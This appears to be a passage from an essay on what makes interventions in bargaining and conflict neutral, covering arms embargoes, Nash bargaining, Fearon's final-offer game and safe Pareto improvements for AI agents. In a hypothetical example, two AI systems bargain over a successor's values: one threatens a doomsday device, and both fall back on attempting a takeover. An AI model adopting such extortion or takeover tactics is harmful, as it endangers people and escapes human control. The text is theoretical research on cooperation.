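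Joseph Raz discussed this problem in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using the example of a country that supplies food to the Reds, who are at war with the Blues, and has no relations with the Blues. Continuing the shipments helps the Reds more than the Blues, and stopping them hinders the Reds more than the Blues. Whether the country stays neutral depends on whether the baseline is its normal trade or no trade. Raz distinguished comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything that matters to the conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties wouldn't want if they weren't in conflict. The Reds would need food even in peacetime, so under narrow neutrality shipments of food can continue, but shipments of tanks could not. The distinction helps less with the kind of aid that most interests a party at war, because an army can eat the food and a government can spend the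 money it saves on weapons.

Cass Sunstein found the same difficulty in American constitutional law. His article "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) is named after a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein argued that the Court had treated the existing distribution of property, and the common-law rules behind it, as natural. It therefore regarded a law as neutral only if it left that distribution alone. But judges and legislatures had made the common law, and they could have made it differently. When the Court upheld a minimum wage in 1937, it described the absence of one as a subsidy to unscrupulous employers.

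Applied to A and B, Sunstein's argument implies that an outsider who could ban the weapon and chooses not to has also chosen a distribution. That seems right, but the argument is strongest when the authority deciding whether to intervene also created the status quo. A government is responsible for the property laws it wrote in a way that a distant state is not responsible for A's arsenal.

### The arms embargo on Yugoslavia

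The United Nations faced this problem in Yugoslavia. In September 1991, as the country was breaking up, the Security Council adopted Resolution 713, which banned deliveries of weapons and military equipment to all of Yugoslavia. The Yugoslav government supported the embargo. It treated all sides alike, but their stocks of weapons were very unequal. The federal army, which Serbs increasingly dominated, had large stocks and access to a domestic arms industry. After Bosnia became independent in 1992, the army left much of its heavy equipment to the Bosnian Serb forces. The Bosnian government had little heavy equipment of its own and was still under the embargo.

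A simple model illustrates how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose one side has 80 units of weapons, the other has 20, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total.

| Situation | Stronger side's weapons | Weaker side's weapons | Stronger side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Embargo, each side then loses 10 in battle | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
| No embargo, each side buys 60 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
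| No embargo, stronger side buys 240 and weaker side 60 | 320 | 80 | 80% |

An embargo preserves the odds as they stand when it begins, though equal losses in battle then make them worse for the weaker side. The embargo greatly helps the stronger side compared with a future in which both sides could buy the same amount, but it changes nothing compared with one in which the stronger side would have bought four times as much as the weaker side.

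The Bosnian government argued that the embargo deprived it of its right under the UN Charter to defend itself. Many states agreed, and in December 1992 the General Assembly urged the Security Council to consider exempting Bosnia. A draft resolution to exempt it failed in June 1993, when six of the Council's fifteen members voted for it and nine abstained.

Britain and France, which had peacekeepers in Bosnia, opposed lifting the embargo. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, said lifting it would create a "level killing field". Both governments expected more weapons to bring more fighting and to endanger the peacekeepers and the aid convoys. The Serbs might also attack before the new weapons arrived, or obtain more weapons from Russia.

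Much of the debate over the arms embargo was about whether more weapons would reduce or increase the suffering, rather than who should win. One can think that the embargo saved lives and also that it favoured the Serbs. It was harder to defend as a neutral measure, because without it the side that most needed weapons would probably have rearmed to some extent. The Croatian and Bosnian governments obtained weapons despite the embargo, so it shifted the odds less than it would have if fully enforced.

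Richard Betts doubted that outsiders should aim for impartiality in civil wars. In "The Delusion of Impartial Intervention" (1994), he argued that a limited and impartial intervention can prolong a war by preventing either side from winning. In Bosnia, the arms embargo held back the government, while sanctions on Serbia and protection for besieged towns held back the Serbs. People fight civil wars over who will rule, and an outsider who favours neither side leaves that question open. Betts thought outsiders could bring peace by helping one side win or by using enough force to impose terms on both.

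The end of the Bosnian war fits Betts's argument fairly well. In 1995 NATO bombed Serb positions, Croatian and Bosnian government forces advanced, and the parties reached a settlement within months. This is only one case, and those who favour decisive intervention still have to choose the right side. But Betts was right that a neutral intervention may prolong the fighting if it keeps two sides evenly matched and neither will back down.

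### Baselines that move

Present holdings and future prospects differ most when one side is advancing. Suppose A holds 0.5 of the resource and gains another 0.05 each month. After a four-month ceasefire, A still holds 0.5, while continued fighting would have brought it to 0.7. The ceasefire therefore preserves A's present holdings but eliminates the 0.2 it expected to gain over those months.

If A could resume its advance afterwards under the same conditions, it would lose only time. But B will probably use the four months to build defences. If these lower A's chance of winning the war from 0.6 to 0.5, A's Nash terms fall from 0.7 to 0.6, even though neither side has moved its front line. A ceasefire that also banned building defences would be closer to neutral but harder to monitor.

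The side that stood to gain from a ceasefire changed during the war in Bosnia. In the spring of 1992, Serb forces were quickly taking territory, so a ceasefire that held everyone in place would have helped the Bosnian government. By the ceasefire of October 1995, Croatian and government forces were advancing, so stopping the fighting helped the Serbs.

"History produces an evolving status quo," as Buchanan wrote in *The Limits of Liberty*, and one can predict where it would lead. A designer could try to preserve that predicted course instead of the current front line, which would mean compensating A for the ground it gave up the chance to take. However, observers can map only the current front line, not where it would have been four months later, so A has an incentive to exaggerate how fast it was advancing, and B can always claim that the advance was about to stall.

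### Baselines that agents create

If agents know which baseline an intervention will respect, they have an incentive to change it beforehand. In November 1951, negotiators in the Korean War agreed that the current line of contact would become the demarcation line if they signed an armistice within 30 days. Otherwise, the line would follow the front on the day they signed. They didn't sign until July 1953, and the armies were still fighting over individual hills in the final weeks. Those battles had other causes too, but capturing a hill could now move the demarcation line.

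Nash's theory of threats describes the same incentive in general terms. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the players' threats produce a disagreement point of (−3, 2). Neither player can get a better bargain by switching threats, even though the first player would suffer badly if they failed to agree.

The risk of having to carry out a threat ordinarily makes A somewhat less willing to build the weapon. If talks fail 20% of the time, the weapon raises A's expected payoff from 0.66 to 0.74, so it is worth 0.08 to A. If an arbitrator instead promises to prevent all fighting by imposing whatever terms the parties' threats would support, A never has to use the weapon. Having it then raises A's payoff from 0.70 to 0.85, so it is worth 0.15.

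This can defeat the purpose of the intervention. Suppose B can build its own weapon, the one that would leave A with 0 and B with −0.2, and that each weapon costs 0.09. Without the arbitrator, neither side gains enough to justify building one, whatever the other side does. With the arbitrator, each gains at least 0.10 by building one, so both build. The weapons offset each other, and the terms stay at 0.7 and 0.3. Together, the two sides spend 0.18 on weapons, more than the 0.08 that arbitration saves them.

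An arbitrator could prevent this by measuring the threats at a date before anyone knew about the scheme, so that weapons built later bring no reward. But that measurement would be out of date, and a side that has since grown stronger for unrelated reasons may refuse to take part. To account for that growth, the arbitrator would have to distinguish weapons built because of the scheme from weapons a side would have built anyway, which again requires a judgment about what would have happened without the scheme.

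### The justification gap

SPIs seem to avoid much of this trouble because they leave every party at least as well off as under a baseline, whatever happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer originally used a default baseline in which each player tells its representative to play the original game as well as it can. But a player could instead give its representative quite different instructions, and might do better with those than with an SPI on the default.

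Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. The gap appears in the running example, where A expects 0.66 by default and 0.68 if conflict is simulated and demands stay the same. Suppose A could instead order its representative to demand 0.8 and never back down. If B gives in 90% of the time and otherwise fights, A expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. A would do better with this order than with the simulation, even though the simulation is a safe improvement on the default.

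A prefers the hard line whenever it thinks B will give in more than 60% of the time. This preference depends on the kind of forecast that SPIs were supposed to make unnecessary. The mathematics doesn't remove the need for that forecast, because Oesterheld and Conitzer define a safe improvement as a relation between two options. Showing that one option beats another doesn't show that it beats a third. Their comparisons also yield only a partial ranking, so many pairs of options may be unranked.

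DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with a transformation that improves on every possible starting strategy, not just the default. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* defines SPIs this way. If A wants to take the hard line, it can do so and replace any resulting war with a simulated one. A then expects 0.78 instead of 0.77, and B expects 0.22 instead of 0.19. Whatever A was going to do, adding the simulation makes both sides better off, provided it doesn't change what either of them does.

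Another proposal, which DiGiovanni attributes to Oesterheld, is for the agents to adopt the SPI first and only then decide whether to make other commitments, such as A's hard line. The order matters because an agent that has already made an incompatible commitment may be unable to adopt the SPI.

Neither proposal removes the need for a baseline when the question is about power. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems bargain over what values to give a successor. One demands half of the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under the SPI, each system keeps its demand, and if these conflict, both try to take over without using the device, which leaves both better off than if it had gone off. The SPI preserves each side's demands whether that side began with a modest proposal or with extortion, so it is neutral with respect to the strategies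 the agents bring to it, regardless of how they came to have them.

### Whether to preserve an extortionist's power

An intervention that weakens extortionists gives them a reason to resist it, or even to punish the victim for trying it. Baumann made this argument for threatener-neutrality in the Center on Long-Term Risk post on surrogate goals.

In the weapons ban example, whether B should press for a plain ban depends on what A does if the attempt fails. B expects 0.04 without a ban, 0.26 under a plain ban, and 0.11 under a neutral ban in which B pays A 0.15 whenever talks fail. Suppose A will accept the neutral ban but may block the plain one. If a failed attempt leaves things as they are, B should press for the plain ban when its chance of success is above about 32%. If A would respond to a failed attempt by using the weapon, which is worth −0.4 to B, the chance must be above about 77%.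 Using the weapon would also leave A with only 0.3, so this punishment makes sense mainly if A expects many later disputes.

The objection to neutrality is that it keeps extortion profitable and may make it more so. Under the neutral ban, A expects 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.81, compared with 0.66 if it had never had a weapon. The weapon is therefore worth 0.15 to A, up from 0.08 before the ban, because A keeps its better terms and no longer risks having to use it. Baumann acknowledges that deflecting threats would not stop a threatener from taking resources or growing stronger with them.

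Whether preserving A's power is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how many new extortionists it attracts. The neutral ban raises each existing victim's expected payoff by 0.07, but each new extortionist lowers somebody's from 0.26 to 0.11, a loss of 0.15. Victims as a group lose if the ban creates more than about one new extortionist for every two that already exist. The ban looks like a reasonable way to get rid of the weapon if few others could build one, but it would be very harmful if anyone could.

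One compromise is to compensate only people who owned their weapons before a fixed date. Existing owners then have less reason to fight the ban, and newcomers gain nothing by acquiring a weapon. But this works only if newcomers believe there will be no second round of compensation, and the first round is evidence that there might be one.

Baumann suggests another way to combine the two approaches. An agent could first adopt a surrogate goal that doesn't change threateners' incentives, and only then consider measures that hurt them, such as a firm refusal to give in. Any punishment for those measures would then target the surrogate goal. This might work against a threatener that doesn't anticipate the second step, but one that does has reason to punish the agent for adopting the surrogate goal, while the agent's original goals are still exposed.

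## Neutral on average and neutral in each case

An intervention can match its baseline on average and still differ from it in every case. Suppose A and B don't yet know which of them a fight would hurt more. Fighting is equally likely to cost A 0.1 and B 0.3, as in the running example, or A 0.3 and B 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.6 either way. The disagreement point is (0.5, 0.1) with the first pair of costs and (0.3, 0.3) with the second, so the Nash terms give A 0.7 with the first pair and 0.5 with the second, an average of 0.6.

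If an intervention removes all the costs, A's terms are 0.6 whichever pair of costs would have applied. The intervention is neutral ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, but ex post it has lowered A's terms by 0.1 if a fight would have hurt B more, or raised them by 0.1 if it would have hurt A more.

The table also includes the cases where bargaining fails, which still happens 20% of the time. "New terms" means that A and B settle on the Nash terms for the new disagreement point.

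| | Costs 0.1, 0.3 | Costs 0.3, 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fights: A, B expect | 0.66, 0.26 | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.56, 0.36 |
| No costs, new terms: A, B expect | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| No costs, old terms: A, B expect | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.60, 0.40 |

Before they know the costs, both sides would accept the new terms, since each expects to gain 0.04. If they then learn that a fight would hurt B more, as in the running example, A refuses because it would lose 0.06. If they learn the opposite, B refuses for the same reason. The agreement therefore has to bind them before they learn the costs.

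Both sides can still gain from signing after some advance news about which of them a fight would hurt more. Let q be the probability that it would hurt B more. A gains from signing if q is below 0.7, and B gains if q is above 0.3, although the terms are neutral on average only when q is exactly 0.5. But if B suspects that A has secretly learned the costs, B should refuse, because A would sign only when signing would make B worse off.

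In the last row, A and B commit to the terms they would have reached with real fights (0.7 or 0.5, depending on the costs) and simulate the fights that would have occurred. The averages are the same as in the row above, but neither side loses in either case, so neither has reason to back out when it learns the costs.

### The price of neutrality in each case

Keeping the old terms requires knowing what each side would get if they disagreed. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that keeping them can be impossible when each side's disagreement payoff is known only to that side. If the payoff frontier is a straight line, a procedure that always produces an efficient result generally can't make a player's expected payoff depend on that player's disagreement payoff.

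Suppose A and B each have a cost of fighting that is independently either 0.1 or 0.3, and each knows only its own. If no dispute ever ends in a real fight, A's payoff is the share it receives, and A wants a larger share whether its cost is high or low. A will therefore claim whichever cost gets it the larger share, which means the procedure can't offer better terms for either claim. To give A better terms when its cost is low, the procedure would have to let some real fights happen, because only a real fight, not a simulated one, makes a bluffer worse off. So when costs are private, an intervention that ends all fighting can't preserve the advantage of the side with the lower cost.

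Neutrality in each case can also expose a party to risk. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) describes a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier who will share a profit of $9 million, $12 million or $15 million, depending on whether each has old or new hardware ready. Each knows only about its own hardware and thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new. The manufacturer is indifferent to risk, while the supplier's utility is the square root of the money it receives. Applying Nash's solution to each case gives the supplier a third of the profit, so a supplier with an old chip gets $4 million or $3 million, depending on the manufacturer's components.

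Paying this supplier $3.5 million in both cases would remove the risk, and changing its pay for a new chip to a flat $4.5 million would leave the manufacturer's expected profit unchanged. De Clippel and colleagues find that this kind of waste generally occurs in smooth bargaining problems, those whose frontiers have no corners. In their example the waste is small, because the supplier with the old chip would give up only about $18,000 to avoid the risk. Likewise, in the last two rows of A and B's table, anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a certain 0.60 to an equal chance of 0.68 or 0.52, even though only the risky option is neutral in each case.

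### A lottery or a division

Without its costs, failed bargaining would give A 0.6 of the resource on average and B 0.4. An arbitrator could hold a lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.6 and B everything otherwise, or could simply divide the resource 60/40. Both leave each side's expected amount the same. But no war between A and B would have ended in a 60/40 division, so only the lottery is neutral with respect to the status-quo distribution of outcomes.

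The lottery and the division also differ in the risk each side bears. If A and B both value a share at its square root, the lottery is worth the same to A as a guaranteed share of 0.36, and to B as a guaranteed share of 0.16, so both would much prefer the division. They would prefer the lottery if the resource were nearly useless when divided.

If only one side dislikes risk, the choice affects the terms of peaceful agreements too. Suppose A values its share in proportion to its size, while B values its own at the square root of its size. If failed talks lead to the fixed division, A gets 0.60. If they lead to the lottery, Nash's solution gives A about 0.73, because B will accept a smaller share to avoid the gamble. Replacing a war with a division of equal average value can therefore greatly reduce the bargaining power of the side that minds risk less.

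Risk aversion can also help the side that has it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* notes that when two players with full information bargain over the chance of getting a dollar, all the standard solutions give a more risk-averse player a larger chance. That makes sense if each player gets a small certain payment if bargaining fails, because a more risk-averse player values that payment more relative to a gamble.

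Two arrangements that are equally good for A today can affect its future strength differently. The lottery leaves one side with everything and the other with nothing to bargain with. If each side's chance of winning the next dispute equals its share of the resources, A's chance averages 60% under both the lottery and the division. If a lead counts for more, so that the chances are proportional to the squares of the shares, A's chance is about 69% under the division but still averages 60% under the lottery.

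There is a moral argument for counting the chance itself. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss two patients who need the same kidney. Many people judge that, whoever gets it, it is better if the other patient had a fair chance. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a similar example against Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. Diamond thought that tossing a coin for an indivisible good was better than simply giving it to one person. If only final results matter, the two are equally good, because either way one person gets it and the other doesn't.

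Testing neutrality in each case requires checking the probabilities as well as the results. Suppose an arbitrator gave A the resource every time talks failed. Whenever A would have won the lottery anyway, the result would be the same, even though B never had a chance with the arbitrator. Someone who checked only single results would miss this difference.

Diamond's argument only partly supports the 0.6 lottery, though. It concerns people with equal claims, who would each get an even chance, while A's 0.6 chance comes from its army. The argument is also most persuasive when the good can't be divided, and A and B can divide theirs.

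### Whose probabilities

So far A and B have agreed on the odds. Suppose instead that A puts its chance of winning a war at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A thinks a lottery that gives it a 0.6 chance of the resource takes 0.1 of the resource from it on average. B thinks it would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war, but the lottery gives it only 0.4. No lottery would seem neutral to both, because the chances they claim add up to 1.3.

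Two sides that disagree about who would win a war may still accept a lottery in its place. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and fighting would cost A 0.1 and B 0.3. A then expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.3, so both prefer any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.65, each would accept, believing that the lottery favours the other. If fighting cost B only 0.1, B would expect 0.5 from war and no lottery would satisfy both. Setting the odds at the average of their beliefs, 0.55, wouldn't solve the problem, since each could then gain by exaggerating its confidence.

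Different beliefs about the costs can also block an intervention that is neutral on average. Suppose A is 80% sure that a fight would hurt B more, and B is 80% sure that it would hurt A more. Under real fights, A expects 0.62 and B expects 0.42. Removing the costs and settling on new terms would give them 0.60 and 0.40, so both refuse.

A guarantee for every outcome solves this problem. If A and B keep the old terms for each pair of costs, they can both sign despite their different beliefs, as with SPIs. But they still won't agree that the intervention is neutral in its benefits, because each expects to gain 0.028 and thinks the other will gain 0.052. The guarantee also doesn't settle the odds for a lottery that replaces a war, which A and B would still dispute.

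Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, do without probabilities. They consider agents who know only that the disagreement point is one of two possibilities, and who judge a bargaining solution by the smaller of the gains it would give them. They prove that under an efficient solution, no agent then gains more in one case while another gains more in the other. If agents judge by the larger gain instead, no solution is efficient, because it is always possible to improve each agent's best case by making its worst case worse. This approach avoids arguments over odds by assuming that everyone is equally pessimistic, which seems a poor description of two sides that each expect to win.

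### Settling before or after the uncertainty is resolved

If A and B expect to learn the costs later, they can either agree on terms now or wait. In the opening example, the timing doesn't affect A's terms on average. If they agree now, the average disagreement point of (0.4, 0.2) supports terms of 0.6 for A, which is also the average of the 0.7 and 0.5 that A could get by waiting. The two are equal because the frontier is straight, so each side's Nash terms change linearly with the disagreement payoffs.

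Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, studied the problem more generally. Bossert and Peters credit them with work on a condition called disagreement point concavity, which requires that every agent does at least as well by settling immediately, on the basis of expected payoffs, as by waiting. In symbols, for a solution F, possible disagreement points d and e, and a probability λ of d,

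F(λd + (1 − λ)e) ≥ λF(d) + (1 − λ)F(e)

for each agent.

On a curved frontier, settling early can give different terms. Suppose A's utility is the square root of its share, B's utility is proportional to its share, and the disagreement utilities are (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5) with equal probability.

| | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | A's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then use Nash's solution | 0.588 | 0.622 | 38% |
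| Use Nash's solution now | 0.590 | 0.652 | 35% |

Both do better by settling now, because A avoids the risk of ending up with only 17% of the resource. In exchange, A gives up three percentage points of its expected share. Early agreement therefore favours B if we measure power by shares, but benefits both if we measure it by utility.

Early agreement can also leave one side worse off. Suppose both sides again value the resource in proportion to the amount, and a rule caps A's share at 0.7. Fighting costs B 0.3, and costs A either 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. If they settle now, A's expected cost is 0.1 and it gets 0.70. If they wait, A gets 0.65 when its cost is high and only the capped 0.70 when its cost is low. A's average share falls to 0.675, so B prefers to wait. Nash's solution therefore violates the condition. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017)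 considers players who can ask a third party to nudge the disagreement point in a random direction. It looks for solutions under which neither player would want to ask, but B would want to under this cap.

A rule of equal gains never has this problem. If each side can gain 0.2 from one disagreement point and 0.1 from another, each can gain at least 0.15 from the midpoint between those points, because the sides can hold an even lottery over the two agreements.

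The parties may also be uncertain about which agreements will be possible. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asks when a group should choose in such cases. He proves that if an efficient rule is linear, meaning that planning early gives exactly the average of the later choices, it must be utilitarian. If the rule only has to ensure that early planning hurts nobody, and also meets Nash's condition about choices from smaller sets, it must be utilitarian or egalitarian. Nash's solution is neither, so under it one party will sometimes gain by delaying.

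Utilitarian rules can't determine how A and B should divide the resource, since every peaceful split has the same total utility. The relative utilitarian solution, a version that doesn't depend on the units of utility, maximises the sum of each side's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives it by replacing Nash's condition about smaller sets with a weak form of linearity. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, reaches the same solution by requiring that randomising over actions makes the parties neither better nor worse off, which conflicts with Diamond's view of the coin toss. But the relative utilitarian solution also ranks every peaceful split between A and B equally, so they could adopt a rule that makes timing irrelevant and still not have settled how to divide the resource.

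Agreeing early also differs from committing early. *Preemption or Wait and See* models two parties who must share a surplus of unknown size. Each can commit to a demand before learning the size or wait until it is public. Committing risks a breakdown if the surplus is too small, but it is still each party's best choice when there is little uncertainty. A and B face a similar temptation in the example with two possible pairs of costs. A could demand slightly under 0.7 and still leave B better off than war whatever the costs, and B could demand slightly under 0.5 and still leave A better off than war. Each demand is more than its maker would get on average by waiting. If both commit, their demands add up to nearly 1.2 and they fight.

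## When agents foresee the intervention and change their demands

A and B may also learn of an intervention before they bargain. Suppose a mediator halves the losses from fighting after A has fixed its demand. The demand stays the same, but A might have chosen a different one if it had known the mediator was coming. "Ex ante" and "ex post" can therefore also mean before and after the agents learn that a fight would bring smaller losses, rather than before and after they learn how it would turn out. An intervention can be neutral for demands already chosen but not for demands chosen with the intervention in mind.

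An SPI need not raise anyone's demands by itself, but agents may demand more because they expect it to soften any conflict that follows. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard in insurance, where people who are insured against a loss take more risks.

### A final offer to an opponent with unknown costs

Fearon analyses a simple game in which one can calculate such a reaction. A makes a single demand x, and B either accepts the remaining 1 − x or fights. Both know A's chance of winning, p, and A's cost of fighting, c_A. Only B knows B's cost, c_B.

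As before, let p be 0.6 and A's cost be 0.1. A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.6. The average is 0.3, which is B's cost in the running example.

War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B fights when its cost is less than x − p. Write z for x − p, the amount A demands beyond its chance of winning. If B's cost is uniform between 0 and C, B fights with probability z/C, and A's expected payoff is

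p + z − (z/C) × (z + c_A)

The first two terms are what A gets if B accepts. The last term subtracts what A loses when B fights, which is the extra z and the cost of the fight. Raising z a little helps A as long as 2z + c_A is less than C. The best demand and the resulting risk of conflict are therefore

x = p + (C − c_A) / 2

risk = (C − c_A) / (2C)

With these numbers, z is 0.25, so A demands 0.85 and B fights about 42% of the time. A's expected payoff is 0.58 × 0.85 + 0.42 × 0.5, or about 0.704. B fights only when its cost is below 0.25, so when it fights, its cost averages 0.125 and its payoff averages 0.275. B's expected payoff is therefore 0.58 × 0.15 + 0.42 × 0.275, or about 0.202.

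B can't reduce the risk of a fight by telling A what fighting would cost B. Fearon adds a stage in which B can announce anything without directly affecting either side's payoff, and proves that A makes the same demand whatever B says, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random. If some announcement led to a smaller demand, B would make it whatever its real cost of fighting, so A would learn nothing from it. An intervention that only opened a channel for talks would therefore change nothing in this game.

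### Halving the costs

Suppose an intervention halves every cost, and both sides know this before A makes its demand. A's cost is then 0.05, and B's is between 0 and 0.3. The formula gives z = 0.125, so A demands 0.725. B fights with probability 0.125/0.3, which is still about 42%.

A expects 0.58 × 0.725 + 0.42 × 0.55, or about 0.652. When B chooses to fight, it now loses 0.0625 on average, so it expects 0.58 × 0.275 + 0.42 × 0.3375, or about 0.301. The expected waste halves, from 0.094 to 0.047. B receives all of that saving and another 0.052 that used to go to A. A's share of their combined expected payoff falls from about 78% to 68%.

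Conflict is as frequent as before because the risk depends only on the ratio of A's cost to B's largest possible cost, and halving both doesn't change the ratio. Even if the distribution isn't uniform, shrinking every cost by the same percentage shrinks the best z by that percentage too, so the same versions of B refuse. Counting failed negotiations would therefore not reveal A's reaction, which was to lower its demand by 0.125.

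If neither side reacts to the intervention, however, both gain. Suppose A still demands 0.85 and B refuses in the same cases as before. A then expects about 0.725 and B about 0.228.

To leave bargaining power unchanged, A must keep its old demand and B must keep accepting what it would have accepted before. Suppose a fight would originally have cost B 0.3, making war worth 0.1 to B, so B accepted 0.15. Halving the cost raises the value of war to 0.25, but B must still accept 0.15. If B is free to decide again while A has to keep its old demand, B fights about 83% of the time. The two sides' combined payoff then falls from 0.906 to 0.854, so the intervention leaves them worse off overall. Holding only one side to its old demand can therefore do more harm than letting both sides adjust.

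| Costs | Who adjusts | A's demand | Conflict | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.850 | 42% | 0.704 | 0.202 |
| All halved | Both | 0.725 | 42% | 0.652 | 0.301 |
| All halved | Neither | 0.850 | 42% | 0.725 | 0.228 |
| All halved | Only B | 0.850 | 83% | 0.600 | 0.254 |
| All halved | Only A | 0.875 | 46% | 0.726 | 0.220 |
| Only A's halved | Both | 0.875 | 46% | 0.726 | 0.188 |
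| Only B's halved | Both | 0.700 | 33% | 0.633 | 0.317 |

If the two sides have promised not to adjust, A gains only about 0.001 by breaking the promise and raising its demand from 0.85 to 0.875, while B loses about 0.009. B, which responds to A's demand, is harder to hold to its old behaviour because it gains about 0.026 by reconsidering which demands to refuse, and A then loses 0.125.

### Cutting only one side's cost

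Moral hazard in the usual sense appears when the intervention protects only A. With A's cost cut to 0.05 and B's costs unchanged, A demands 0.875 and the risk of conflict rises from 42% to 46%. The intervention would have saved 0.021 on average if the risk had not changed. The extra conflicts cancel more than half of that saving, and B ends up worse off than before.

The harm can be much larger. Suppose A's cost of war was originally 0.6. A would then demand 0.6, which B always accepts, so there would be no fighting. If an intervention reduces A's cost to 0.1, A demands 0.85 and B fights 42% of the time. A's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.704, but B's falls from 0.4 to 0.202, so their combined payoff falls by 0.094. Fearon proves that in this game the risk of war is always positive when A's cost is small enough.

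Protecting only B has the opposite effect. A lowers its demand to 0.7 because a larger demand would now provoke too many fights, and conflict becomes rarer. A expects 0.071 less than before, so it would object to this intervention.

The risk of fighting can change even when the demand doesn't. If A's cost falls to 0.05 and B's largest possible cost falls to 0.55, the two reductions cancel in the formula and A still demands 0.85. But B now fights about 45% of the time, because its cost is more likely to be below 0.25. Both sides still gain slightly because fighting is less costly.

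The game puts B at a disadvantage because only A makes an offer. A longer negotiation would let B make counteroffers and both sides learn about each other, so these figures are not forecasts. But the reasoning behind them applies more generally. An agent that weighs a larger share against a greater risk of conflict will usually change its demand when conflict becomes less damaging, and the direction of the change depends on whose losses have fallen.

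### Three conditions on demands

DiGiovanni gives working definitions that separate these effects. They apply to an agent's program, here meaning the instructions the agent commits to follow. An SPI transforms the agents' original programs into new ones.

| Condition | Each agent makes the same demands as |
|---|---|
| Demand preservation | in its original program |
| Participation independence | it would have made if the others had not taken part in the SPI |
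| Foreknowledge independence | it would have made if it had believed that the others would not take part |

The last two conditions also include the first. DiGiovanni admits that the notion of a program's "demands" isn't fully precise.

The two AI systems that demanded 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor's values each preserve their demand by submitting a renegotiation program. The first system's program demands 50% whether or not the other side's program renegotiates. If the other program does renegotiate but the other side refuses the demand, the first system proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The second system's program works the same way, with a demand of 80%.

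Anyone who can read these programs can check that the figure is the same in both branches. If the second system had demanded 80% from those who refused to renegotiate and 90% from those who agreed, they would have had a reason to refuse.

But an observer can't tell from the code how the second system arrived at 80%. Perhaps it would have demanded only 60% if it had expected the doomsday device to go off whenever the two demands clashed. It can raise both figures to 80% in advance, and the SPI will then preserve the inflated demand, because demand preservation is a property of the transformation and does not limit the demands that agents bring to it.

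DiGiovanni separates the other two conditions with an example. An agent demands 60% of the pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part, it would have demanded only 50%, so it violates foreknowledge independence. The agent's demand depends on what it expects when choosing that demand, and is already fixed by the time it learns the counterpart's decision.

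A can end up in the same position in the final-offer game, where it has to write down one demand in advance. Suppose A expects B to join an arrangement that halves A's cost of fighting, and to keep its old acceptance rule. A then writes down 0.875. If B stays out, A is held to that demand, though it would have chosen 0.85 had it known. Real fights, at the original cost, then happen 46% of the time instead of 42%. A loses about 0.001 by its mistake, and B loses about 0.014 despite having stayed out.

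Foreknowledge independence would prevent this. DiGiovanni finds the condition attractive because an AI system that satisfied it would make the same demands of systems that refuse to use SPIs as it would without the intervention, so the intervention at least wouldn't make conflict with them more likely. The agenda says the precise argument for requiring the condition is less clear, though some SPI researchers consider it important.

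Under participation independence, A's demand is the same whether or not B takes part, so taking part can't weaken B's bargaining position, and B doesn't need to refuse in order to protect itself. But this doesn't show that B's position is as strong as it would have been if nobody had thought of the arrangement, because it only compares joining with refusing after A has decided how to bargain.

### Choosing a more aggressive representative

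An agent that keeps its demands fixed usually has a principal who chose it. A government appoints negotiators, and a company selects the AI system that will bargain for it. Vojtech Kovarik objects to SPIs because he expects these principals to react too. Once they know that SPIs make conflict less damaging, they have reason to pick representatives that bargain more aggressively.

Kovarik imagines that the principals have already sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. A fairy whose existence nobody suspected then offers a magical contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones for everyone. The contract is neutral because nobody could have prepared for it. Kovarik claims that for an SPI to work fully as intended, everyone must behave outside the immediate dispute as if no such contract existed.

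In his example, bandits meet a merchant's caravan carrying goods worth 10, and each side spends 1 on food. If armed bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the sides split the rest, which leaves each with 3 after food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, and the caravan's payoff is −2. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as it would have to armed bandits. The caravan then gets 4 if it gives in and 9 if it resists.

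The merchant who instructs the caravans can keep the promise to treat both kinds of bandit alike and still change how the caravans respond to both. If a fraction u of the bandits come unarmed, the caravan's average payoff is 11u − 2 from always resisting and u + 3 from always giving in, so resisting is better when more than half of the bandits are unarmed. The caravan is in B's position in the final-offer game, deciding which demands to refuse, and the temptation is again strong.

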